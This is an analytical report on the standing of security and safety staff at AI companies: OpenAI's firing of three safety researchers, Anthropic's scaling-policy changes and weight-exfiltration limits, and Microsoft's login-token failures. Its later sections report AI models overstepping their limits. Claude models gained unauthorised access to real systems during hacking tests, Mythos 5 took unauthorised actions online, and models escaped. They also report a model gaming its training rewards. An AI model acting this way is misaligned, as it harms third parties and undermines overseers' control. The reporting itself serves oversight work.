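On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The first version of the story did not name them, but according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), the Journal later identified them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

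Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang was a programme manager. The three researchers credit her with coining the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

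OpenAI dismissed the researchers in the same few days that it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, The New York Times published its story about the ignored warnings, and staff found the recording device. The engineer accused of planting the device was arrested more than a week after the dismissals, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) places the arrest first. Nobody has shown that either the Times story or the device led to the dismissals, though both would have made management more worried about leaks.

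After a week of silence, the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and other oversight groups on 8 October. They denied the allegations and wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied on X the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" and that it did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

### The rule they were said to have broken

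OpenAI has never publicly named the rule it says the three researchers broke. Its first statement said that they had violated policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". By 9 October the company was citing "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator, but did not directly answer a question about which policies the three had broken, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

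The researchers say that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

Korbak said the company's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him OpenAI no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He received no details and nothing in writing.

Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any. Part of his job was working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can follow what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. According to the letter, OpenAI directors and executives supported this work, and Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

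Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She said she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI's first statement, made a week before Wang told her story, used the word "accessing", which fits her case. OpenAI therefore probably didn't invent that complaint to answer her, though it could still have been a pretext, as the researchers believe.

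### The Signal chats and the letter from Congress

More details came out later in October. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly looked through the researchers' personal phones. The three had been using Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at the nonprofit Redwood Research. They had set their messages to delete automatically after a chosen time. Free Press Journal adds that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs. Nobody has explained how the company got access to the phones or whether the owners agreed.

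Disappearing messages are a sensible precaution for anyone who works with secrets, because a thief who gets the phone will find less on it, but they also look suspicious to an investigator. Once the messages are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether a secret was revealed. Greenblatt could still say what he remembers. OpenAI had allowed Redwood, like METR, to examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident, so some contact between Redwood and OpenAI staff was legitimate. How much was legitimate depends on terms that OpenAI has not published.

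On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Sam Altman. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who share safety information. They gave him until 13 November to answer.

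### What the security team did

Very little is public about the security team's role. A security guard took Korbak's badge and walked him out of the building. The published accounts do not say who ran the investigation, who looked at the phones or who decided on dismissal, and they do not mention Dane Stuckey. OpenAI's corporate security staff may well have gathered the evidence, since that is normally their work, but this is a guess. The head of safety told Korbak the decision, which may mean that the safety team's own management made it, or only that a manager was passing it on.

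If Wang asked the IT department to close her access to the inbox, as she says, the company neglected its own compartmentalisation policy. It is unclear whether the security team or another department was responsible.

### Two readings of the case

According to OpenAI, the three researchers repeatedly mishandled sensitive information, and the company treated them as it would have treated anyone else. The researchers believe OpenAI used its confidentiality rules to remove people whose safety work had become inconvenient.

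Confidentiality and safety are hard to separate in this case because the same fact can be both a trade secret and a warning. On 1 September The Information published an article about concerns over the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, which the researchers deny leaking. According to Bot Mutiny, TechCrunch describes the subject as designs that make models less monitorable. If a new design improves a model but hides more of its reasoning, the design is an algorithmic secret, and outside safety experts would want to know how it affects monitoring. A researcher may be unable to explain the effect without hinting at the design. A security manager would reasonably want both restricted to a few people, while a safety researcher would want at least the effect discussed more widely.

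The evidence counts against the simplest version of the researchers' complaint, that OpenAI punished them for criticising it in public. On 10 September Balesni wrote that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans. The next day Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) found no reporting that connected remarks like these to the dismissals. OpenAI also shared an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three and strongly agreed with their recommendations. The memo is weak evidence, since praise is easy to write, but OpenAI had tolerated Korbak's post for weeks, and a company that wanted to silence its critics would have had other targets.

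The narrower complaint that OpenAI punished people for working too closely with outside evaluators is harder to dismiss. Two of the three say OpenAI gave them roughly this reason. OpenAI's statement that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an evaluator implies that the sharing was part of it. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers wrote in their letter that the company was developing its rules "in real time" during an unprecedented investigation. A general ban on sharing secrets can be clear and still give little guidance to an employee whose job is to explain an incident to outsiders.

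OpenAI's public silence about the details proves little, because employers seldom discuss dismissals, both to avoid lawsuits and to respect privacy. Those reasons don't explain why it would give Korbak no details and nothing in writing. Balesni invited the company to write to the three researchers directly with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not.

Both readings are probably partly right. The researchers probably did some things that someone reading the rules strictly would object to, such as using disappearing messages for work-related conversations, and OpenAI chose the most severe penalty at a time when it was most worried about leaks. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have dismissed a product engineer for the same conduct.

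The case may make the work of OpenAI's security staff harder, because they depend on people to report their own mistakes, such as a lost laptop or an email opened in error. If Wang's account is right, she reported her mistake within minutes and OpenAI still dismissed her for it. Colleagues who believe her may keep quiet about their own mistakes, even if OpenAI had better, undisclosed reasons for dismissing her.

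The conflict predates this case. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind signed an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about AI risks. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the signatories offered few details. The criticism was fair, but people bound by confidentiality have trouble answering it because the details that would make a warning convincing may be the ones they promised to keep secret.

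### Safeguards that would tell the cases apart

Whistleblower laws mostly protect reports to government or within the company, so someone accused of telling a private nonprofit too much can't be sure of protection. A company would have to create most of the useful safeguards itself.

The simplest safeguard is written permission for contact with evaluators, naming the employees who may talk to them, the subjects and documents they may discuss, and the channel they should use. With such a document, OpenAI could have shown Korbak any term he had broken, and would have had no case on this point if he had broken none. However, a manager who dislikes an evaluator's questions can narrow the permission, and employees will be less frank in a channel that the company monitors. Putting the terms into the evaluator's contract would help, because the company could not then narrow them without the evaluator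 noticing. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It has not said whether they will cover conversations with its staff.

A record of whether each investigation began with a leaked document or with a person would also be useful. Investigators who start with a document and trace who opened it are looking for a leaker. If they start with a person and search his messages for violations, they will probably find some, because most employees of a company with many rules about information have broken at least one. Security staff could keep this record themselves, and it would protect them from the accusation that they had pursued somebody on management's behalf.

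Neither measure helps much if the managers who felt embarrassed by an employee also judge the evidence. An independent reviewer could see the confidential material without publishing it and compare the penalty with what others received for similar conduct. Parts of this case would be quick to check, since Wang's request to the IT department and her message to the executive should both have left records, and Balesni's managers could say what he had told them. By 11 October, Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review.

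The Safety and Security Committee, to which the researchers sent their letter, is an obvious candidate to investigate the dismissals. But it has no known investigative staff, and some of its members might be witnesses, since Balesni says that directors supported his work. An outside lawyer would have more time and fewer ties, provided that the lawyer reported to the committee and not to the executives who had approved the dismissals. An equally practical safeguard for security staff is the right to refuse an investigation when there has been no leak. No account of OpenAI's rules mentions such a right.

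## Security requirements in Anthropic's scaling policy

At OpenAI, a security manager who wanted to delay a project usually had to win the argument as a deadline approached. Anthropic tried to settle some of these arguments in advance. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm until it had matching protections.

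A rule like this shifts the burden of proof. Normally, security staff must convince executives that a weakness justifies a delay. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that reaches a set level of ability (a capability threshold) has to wait until the company can show that its protections are good enough. An engineer who needs six more weeks to finish a control can point to a public promise from the chief executive. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by a co-developer of the idea, describes one original goal as creating "forcing functions" that would make companies work urgently on protections.

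The commitment is weaker if the people who judge whether the threshold has been met also want the launch, or if the company can change the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

### Who decides

Anthropic first applied its stricter protections in May 2025, under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3, the stricter level, had a deployment standard to prevent misuse by customers and a security standard to prevent theft of the weights. The most important threshold that year was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

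The procedure went as follows:

1. *Testing.* Staff tested a model thoroughly if it was notably more capable than the last one they had tested, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The responsible scaling officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a test.
2. *Judging the threshold.* Staff wrote up the results, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. If the company couldn't show that it was, it had to treat the model as having crossed.
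3. *Certifying the protections.* Staff wrote a second report on the protections, and the same two people decided whether these met the standard. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, before going ahead. They did not need the approval of either.
4. *Granting exceptions.* The same two could approve quicker interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, if these gave the same assurance as the full standard.
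5. *Failing the test.* If no interim measure was adequate, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

The CISO had no role in this procedure. The security team presumably supplied most of the evidence on protections, and the company promised to ask internal teams for feedback, but a CISO who thought the protections inadequate could only advise. The responsible scaling officer had much more power. This officer approved training and deployment decisions, reviewed major contracts, monitored whether the work had enough resources and received anonymous reports of violations.

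This gave a worried CISO one person to persuade, the officer whose job was to make the policy work. However, the officer shared the final decision with the chief executive, who is also responsible for revenue. Anthropic did not explain what would happen if the two disagreed.

Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance, and in October 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run others without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal, which seems fair. One of its remedies was to lengthen the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but it also shows how easily a company that breaks its own rule can respond by loosening it.

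Security staff probably had more say over everyday work than over the certification of new models. In the same month, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 in which the security team would review all infrastructure changes and an executive council would oversee the security programme. These reviews could delay a researcher's work on any day, whereas certification might come up only once or twice a year.

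### The ASL-3 standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 as its first model under ASL-3, although the company had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, so the company could not rule out the need for the standard and applied it as a precaution.

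Anthropic had been building the protections since at least October 2024. After launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it decided to apply them to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that they were necessary, because it expected new models to approach the threshold soon. The rule thus gave the security team's projects a deadline. It is less clear whether the rule would have delayed a release, since the protections and the model were ready together and there is no sign that Anthropic held back a finished model while engineers completed a control.

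The security standard covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, some insiders, and state programmes that attack many targets with common techniques. It did not cover states that single out Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic excluded them because tests should confirm that the model would add little to what such attackers could already do. This reasoning holds for weapons, since a government with its own weapons programme needs little help from a chatbot, but not for commercial or military competition, where a foreign government might want the weights to use or copy the model.

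Anthropic described more than 100 new controls. The main ones were these:

- *Two-party control.* An employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's permission, which expired automatically.
- *Approved software only.* Company computers would run only programs on an approved list.
- *Stricter code changes.* Some changes to the most sensitive code needed extra reviews, and Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help with the routine ones so that engineers would not slow down much.
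- *Limits on outbound data.* Anthropic restricted how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

Two-party control gives ordinary colleagues some of the authority over access. The security team built the approval system, but a fellow engineer can approve a request, and engineers who do so out of politeness weaken the control.

The policy also helped with staffing by giving the security department a published minimum size, which few CISOs have. Anthropic expected the standard to require roughly 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work in security or related roles, and it reported 5.2 per cent when it activated the standard, though it could have reached that figure partly by counting "security-adjacent" jobs generously.

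Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining work, so someone had allowed some staff or systems to bypass the new controls. The company did not publish how many exceptions there were or who had approved them. That information would be better evidence of the security team's real authority than the list of controls is.

### The change to the insider rule

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended the security standard. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from its scope were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders and all state-compromised ones.

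Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the model weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of skill or training. All other insiders are basic insiders. After the change, the standard required protection against a salesperson who tries to break into the weight servers, but not against a researcher who can ask for permission to use them.

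Critics could argue that Anthropic narrowed the standard to fit the security it had ready. Researchers with access are the insiders best placed to steal the weights, and RAND's SL3, which sounds equivalent, covers insiders. The timing also looks bad. If the company had discovered in April that it couldn't stop such people, its own rules would have required it to finish the work, adopt an interim measure or wait. Changing the definition was easier. Anthropic's update page called the change a minor revision to a footnote.

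Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It wanted to prevent large numbers of people from using a model without safeguards to make weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably gets round a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft was. Only a small number of employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little to the overall risk. The policy's other ASL-3 threshold concerned AI that could replace a junior researcher. There, the company mostly worried that the AI itself would sabotage its work, which requires no theft.

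The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable, but it leaves out how much damage a single theft can do. Anthropic can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but it can't take back weights that an employee has published, and anyone with enough computing power can then use the model without safeguards. The small number of possible thieves makes a theft unlikely but doesn't reduce the damage. The changelog also doesn't explain why Anthropic reached this conclusion a week before the standard took effect rather than when it wrote the earlier version.

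The excluded researchers still faced controls. Two-party control applied to them, and a limit on outbound data slows a thief equally whether or not the thief has authorised access. Anthropic also promised to strengthen its protection against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. The amendment mainly changed what the company had to certify, so a security manager who wanted money for insider defences could no longer argue that the launch depended on them.

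The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* made a broader complaint about the company's promises around the launch. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic had dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models for the level below. One reader replied that companies that neither admit the risks nor take reasonable precautions are far worse. That is probably true, but a policy that gives security staff authority in advance still has to be followed in the weeks before a launch, whatever other companies do.

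### How a limit on outbound data works

Limits on outbound data make model weights harder to steal because the weights are large and a thief inside the system still has to send them out. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them until it would be very hard to copy a model unnoticed.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. Over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours. If the company lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the system, copying them takes 200 days. A thief might first compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which makes the model somewhat worse but still useful.

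| Daily limit | Days to copy 2,000 GB | Days to copy a compressed 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB | 200 | 50 |
| 100 GB | 20 | 5 |
| 1,000 GB | 2 | half a day |

At the lowest limit, the security team has months to notice the theft, and a newer model may have replaced the stolen one before the copy is complete. In practice the thief would have to go even slower, because using the whole allowance every day would block everyone else's traffic and quickly attract attention. The limit has to apply to the whole system, because if each of 20 machines could send 10 gigabytes a day, the thief could use all of them and finish in 10 days.

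The limit would immediately restrict researchers. If 500 people shared 10 gigabytes a day, each would have 20 megabytes. Sending a 300-gigabyte dataset to an outside partner would use up everybody's allowance for a month, so the security team would have to approve an exception or the partner would have to work on Anthropic's machines. Customer traffic would also need an exception. If 50 million people each received 2,000 characters of answers a day, the text alone would come to 100 gigabytes, ten times the limit. The company must therefore give its products a separate route that carries only text, and monitor that route for hidden data.

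Whoever grants these exceptions has a good deal of power over research. Anthropic has not published its limits on outbound data or named the person who sets them. It did report that, as a side benefit, its staff had to work out how data was leaving the company's systems before they could restrict it. Algorithmic secrets are too small for these limits to protect.

### What version 3.4 keeps and drops

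Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. The latest version found, *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (2026), took effect on 8 July. It keeps much of the procedure but removes most of the automatic consequences.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Final judgement | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The same two, plus the board and the trust if the case rests largely on other companies' models posing similar risks |
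| Existing ASL-3 protections | Required above the threshold | Anthropic promises to maintain or improve them |
| If security isn't ready | Training pauses, and in the last resort Anthropic deletes the weights | A delay is compulsory only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Security once AI greatly speeds up AI research | At least a standard that protects against states | A recommendation to the whole industry |
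| Share of staff in security | Roughly 5 to 10 per cent | No figure |

Anthropic must delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider a pause.

Anthropic says it made the change because one company can't make the world safe alone. If it stopped while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Will DePue made a similar argument about OpenAI, but Anthropic published its version as policy. The argument also applies to theft, because a thief who finds one company well defended can steal a similar model from another. Security at a single company therefore matters most when that company is ahead, and Anthropic has retained a binding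 commitment for that case.

The argument is less convincing for measures that cause little delay. A company can limit its researchers' access to the weights without falling years behind, and Anthropic could have kept a requirement to finish such work before training its next model. Under the new policy, a security manager can still appeal to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which Anthropic grades itself, though Anthropic calls them ambitious goals rather than hard commitments. It has met some of them, including launching several experimental security projects by April. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also records that staff met a goal on testing safeguards against misuse in October, almost three months early.

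*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomed the greater openness but noted that this openness still relied largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Those points are fair, though security staff can still cite a hard commitment in a meeting even if their company might break it.

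The new version still gives the CISO no named role, but it gives some other people more power. The trust can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Staff can report violations to at least one executive who does not answer to the responsible scaling officer. At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports, although earlier in 2026 all regular staff were due to receive them. Anthropic cut the number partly for security reasons, because some details were too sensitive to share so widely, and this left fewer people able to check the company's reasoning.

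The policy also covers insiders again, but as an aspiration. Anthropic recommends that companies whose AI greatly speeds up research prevent even a malicious employee with the highest access, up to the chief executive, from misusing the models catastrophically. That is far stricter than the 2025 standard, but Anthropic doesn't promise to achieve it. It plans to keep logs of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models.

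### The threshold Anthropic crossed in November 2026

The difference between the two versions became important on 10 November 2026, when Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen from current ones. A document published the day before had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself.

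The 2025 policy had a similar threshold that also counted projected progress. Before training or deploying a model at that level, Anthropic would have needed, at a minimum, security good enough to stop states from stealing the weights. The definitions differ in detail, and the old policy let Anthropic lower its requirements if a rival had already crossed the threshold without protections. Still, a CISO in 2025 could have expected this announcement to stop work until the defences were ready. Under version 3.4, it leads to reports, outside review and research projects. Neither of that version's compulsory delays seems to apply, since OpenAI and Google are close competitors and, after models escaped over the summer, few people would call every competitor's safety case strong.

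On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced this in an essay. It is unknown whether the CISO asked for the pause.

The pause does more to prevent misuse than to prevent theft, because a thief can copy a model's weights as soon as Anthropic has trained it. For that reason, the old policy applied its security standard to training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Anthropic is presumably continuing to train models.

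According to The Next Web, on 12 June the White House cited national security in barring foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order cut off more employees in a day than any security team at a frontier AI company is known to have done.

### The security drive of April 2026

The best evidence that Anthropic's security staff have real influence comes from outside the scaling policy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the security team directed a company-wide effort to harden its defences from early April, "superseding other work (including research) where necessary". The team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its protection, because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and staff were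 using AI agents on a scale that the old monitoring couldn't handle.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to help, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these moves alongside the July incidents, but Anthropic says the moves came earlier.

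In August, a product executive at OpenAI reassigned the company's engineers after OpenAI's models had broken into another company. At Anthropic, the security team led the work before any public incident. The exit criteria also mattered, because a product manager could not simply decide that the engineers had done enough. However, this is Anthropic's own account, given a month after it disclosed an embarrassing failure. Anthropic did not explain who could overrule the security team or whether any research team refused.

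The list of results also shows what the 2025 standard left undone. Eleven months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic was still reducing the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that held weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, which goes further than limiting its speed.

### The incidents of July and August

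The April work missed the place where things went wrong. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests, with their usual safeguards switched off, in an environment run by an outside partner. They had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left the connection open. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's own tests, in which the model was allowed to use the internet.

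Anthropic wrote that the incidents reflected "a failure of operational security", but later in the same post it wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the three incidents it disclosed in July. The two statements are consistent if "internal" means its own machines. But Anthropic chose the partner, supplied models without safeguards and, by its own account, relied largely on a single layer of defence. It reviewed only a sample of the test records, mostly afterwards, and began the investigation that uncovered the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed its own.

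The scaling policy was of little use here because its security standards protect model weights from theft, while these incidents involved the company's models getting into other people's systems. The policy also did not specify when a hacking test had to stop. Anthropic nevertheless paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026) called this a pause in the training of unreleased models, which sounds broader than what Anthropic described.

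Before restarting, Anthropic built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to probe or escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to run hacking tests without internet access by default, check the settings before each test and tell the model what it must not touch. Some of the riskiest training environments were still off at the end of August, awaiting human review.

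Anthropic had already stopped part of its work over training problems. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, and staff flagged faults in over 10 per cent of the environments in use. But a right to stop work doesn't help when the person holding it thinks the alarm is wrong. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake with the alert of 27 June.

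### Internal disputes at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security and were turned down. No known report describes the same happening at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but the lack of reports doesn't show that it hasn't happened.

Most of what outsiders know about security at Anthropic comes from Anthropic, while much of what they know about OpenAI comes from unhappy employees and journalists. A company writing about itself can leave out internal disputes and report only the decisions. Some of the decisions Anthropic describes as superseding research "where necessary" probably involved heated meetings. OpenAI has also attracted more press attention, and its firings, lawsuits and boardroom crisis gave employees more reasons to talk. Reuters described open working practices at both companies, so some Anthropic staff may well have made the same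 complaints about access that OpenAI's did.

Anthropic may actually have fewer such disputes. It told staff in advance which protections a model would need, gave them a way to report violations anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop anyone raising safety concerns. It also acted on its security team's worries in April without a public scandal. This does not rule out a suppressed warning, but employees with complaints have less need to take them to the press.

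Even less is known about Google DeepMind. Two people from DeepMind signed the 2024 letter about confidentiality agreements, but the letter concerned AI risks in general. The former Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets shows that Google has insider problems too, but the charges don't reveal whether a security manager had asked for tighter controls beforehand. DeepMind also belongs to a much larger company, so a dispute over its security might never reach anyone outside Google's security department.

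Anthropic's policy entitles its board to quarterly updates on reports of violations, including unfounded ones. Comparing the companies by the number of those reports, and how often they led to a change, would be much fairer than comparing them by the number of newspaper stories.

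## Microsoft before and after the 2023 theft of government email

The reforms at OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent to show whether security staff keep the influence they gain after an incident. Microsoft's reforms are older and are the best documented at a large technology company. Microsoft also builds its own AI models and hosts other companies' models on its cloud, and it once rejected a warning that turned out to be right.

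### Andrew Harris and the login flaw

In June 2024 the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica reported on Andrew Harris, who had joined Microsoft in 2014 after nearly seven years working for the Defense Department. His team responded to hacks of Microsoft's most sensitive customers. While investigating a break-in at a technology company in 2016, he found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS), a Microsoft program that let employees log in once to open nearly everything they used at work.

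AD FS ran on the customer's own server. It issued each user a token, a piece of data signed with a secret key, which Microsoft's cloud accepted as proof of identity. A hacker who got into the server could copy the key and forge a token for any user. The cloud would treat the hacker as a legitimate user, so the customer would see almost nothing unusual. In 2018 Harris learned that a forged token also got past multifactor authentication, an extra check such as a texted code.

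Harris took the problem to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need fixing. Its staff declined to act because a hacker would first have to break into the customer's server. They called that the "security boundary", a term they had not yet formally defined. Harris then asked the login products team to tell customers to turn off single sign-on until Microsoft had a permanent fix. "Everyone violently agreed with me that this is a huge issue," he told ProPublica, but he said they strongly opposed moving quickly.

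According to Harris, a product manager objected that a public warning would tip off hackers and that the change would stop federal employees from using their mandatory smart cards to reach cloud services. That could annoy the government just as Microsoft was hoping for a share of a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract. Single login was also a selling point against Okta, a rival whose customers had to log in twice. Harris recalled the manager calling it a business decision, not a technical one.

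Some of these objections were reasonable. The smart-card problem was real, and a customer was already in serious trouble if hackers had broken into its server. About ten researchers were also dismissive when the security company CyberArk described the same weakness to them in a private chat.

The argument for secrecy no longer held after CyberArk published the method in 2017, along with a demonstration hackers could copy. Harris went back to both teams, but neither changed its answer. Microsoft could have told customers about the risk and let them choose between convenience and safety. Harris himself told the New York Police Department, which agreed to switch the feature off.

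Harris has an interest in the story, since he now works for CrowdStrike, a Microsoft competitor, and it hurt his pride that CyberArk got the credit for discovering the flaw. But three people who worked with him remembered his complaints from the time, a police official confirmed their meeting, and Microsoft did not dispute the account. A Microsoft spokesperson said that the company's assessment had gone through multiple reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus", and that Microsoft considers disruption to customers, how easily hackers could exploit a flaw, and what other protections exist. These are fair reasons for thinking the flaw wasn't urgent, but they don't resolve Harris's complaint that some of the people who made the decision also had sales to protect.

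Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke of the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into companies and federal agencies, many of them through the software supplier SolarWinds. The hackers used forged tokens to take data from several agencies, including the one that maintains the US nuclear weapons stockpile. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that they had used the technique in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. After the attack, Microsoft advised customers to switch off single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. Doing so earlier would have limited the damage but not prevented the attack.

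Harris had more informal standing than most security engineers. He was a recognised expert with a Microsoft patent and was willing to go outside the chain of command. But former employees told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing new features, and that the response centre was short of staff and received hundreds or even thousands of reports a month. Harris made his last complaint in his exit interview, to a vice-president who ran the cloud security division and oversaw the response centre. He said Microsoft had "no inspector general-type thing".

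### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought together government and industry experts to investigate major hacks, describes how they did it in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

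The attack resembled the one Harris had worried about, except that this time the hackers had stolen one of Microsoft's own keys. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw made business and government mailboxes accept these tokens too, so the hackers had access to essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

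Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand. It stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage, presumably because managers wanted to avoid another one, which every customer would have noticed immediately. It did not finish an automatic replacement system, and the old key went unnoticed for two years.

The State Department discovered the theft through an alert that its security team had written to detect unusual access to mail. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium licence.

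The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It said the company had neglected security investment and careful risk management. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, which suggests that the attack was foreseeable. The board also criticised Microsoft for publishing a probable explanation of the theft and leaving it uncorrected for six months, although the company had soon learned that it had no evidence for it. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". By the end of the review, the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

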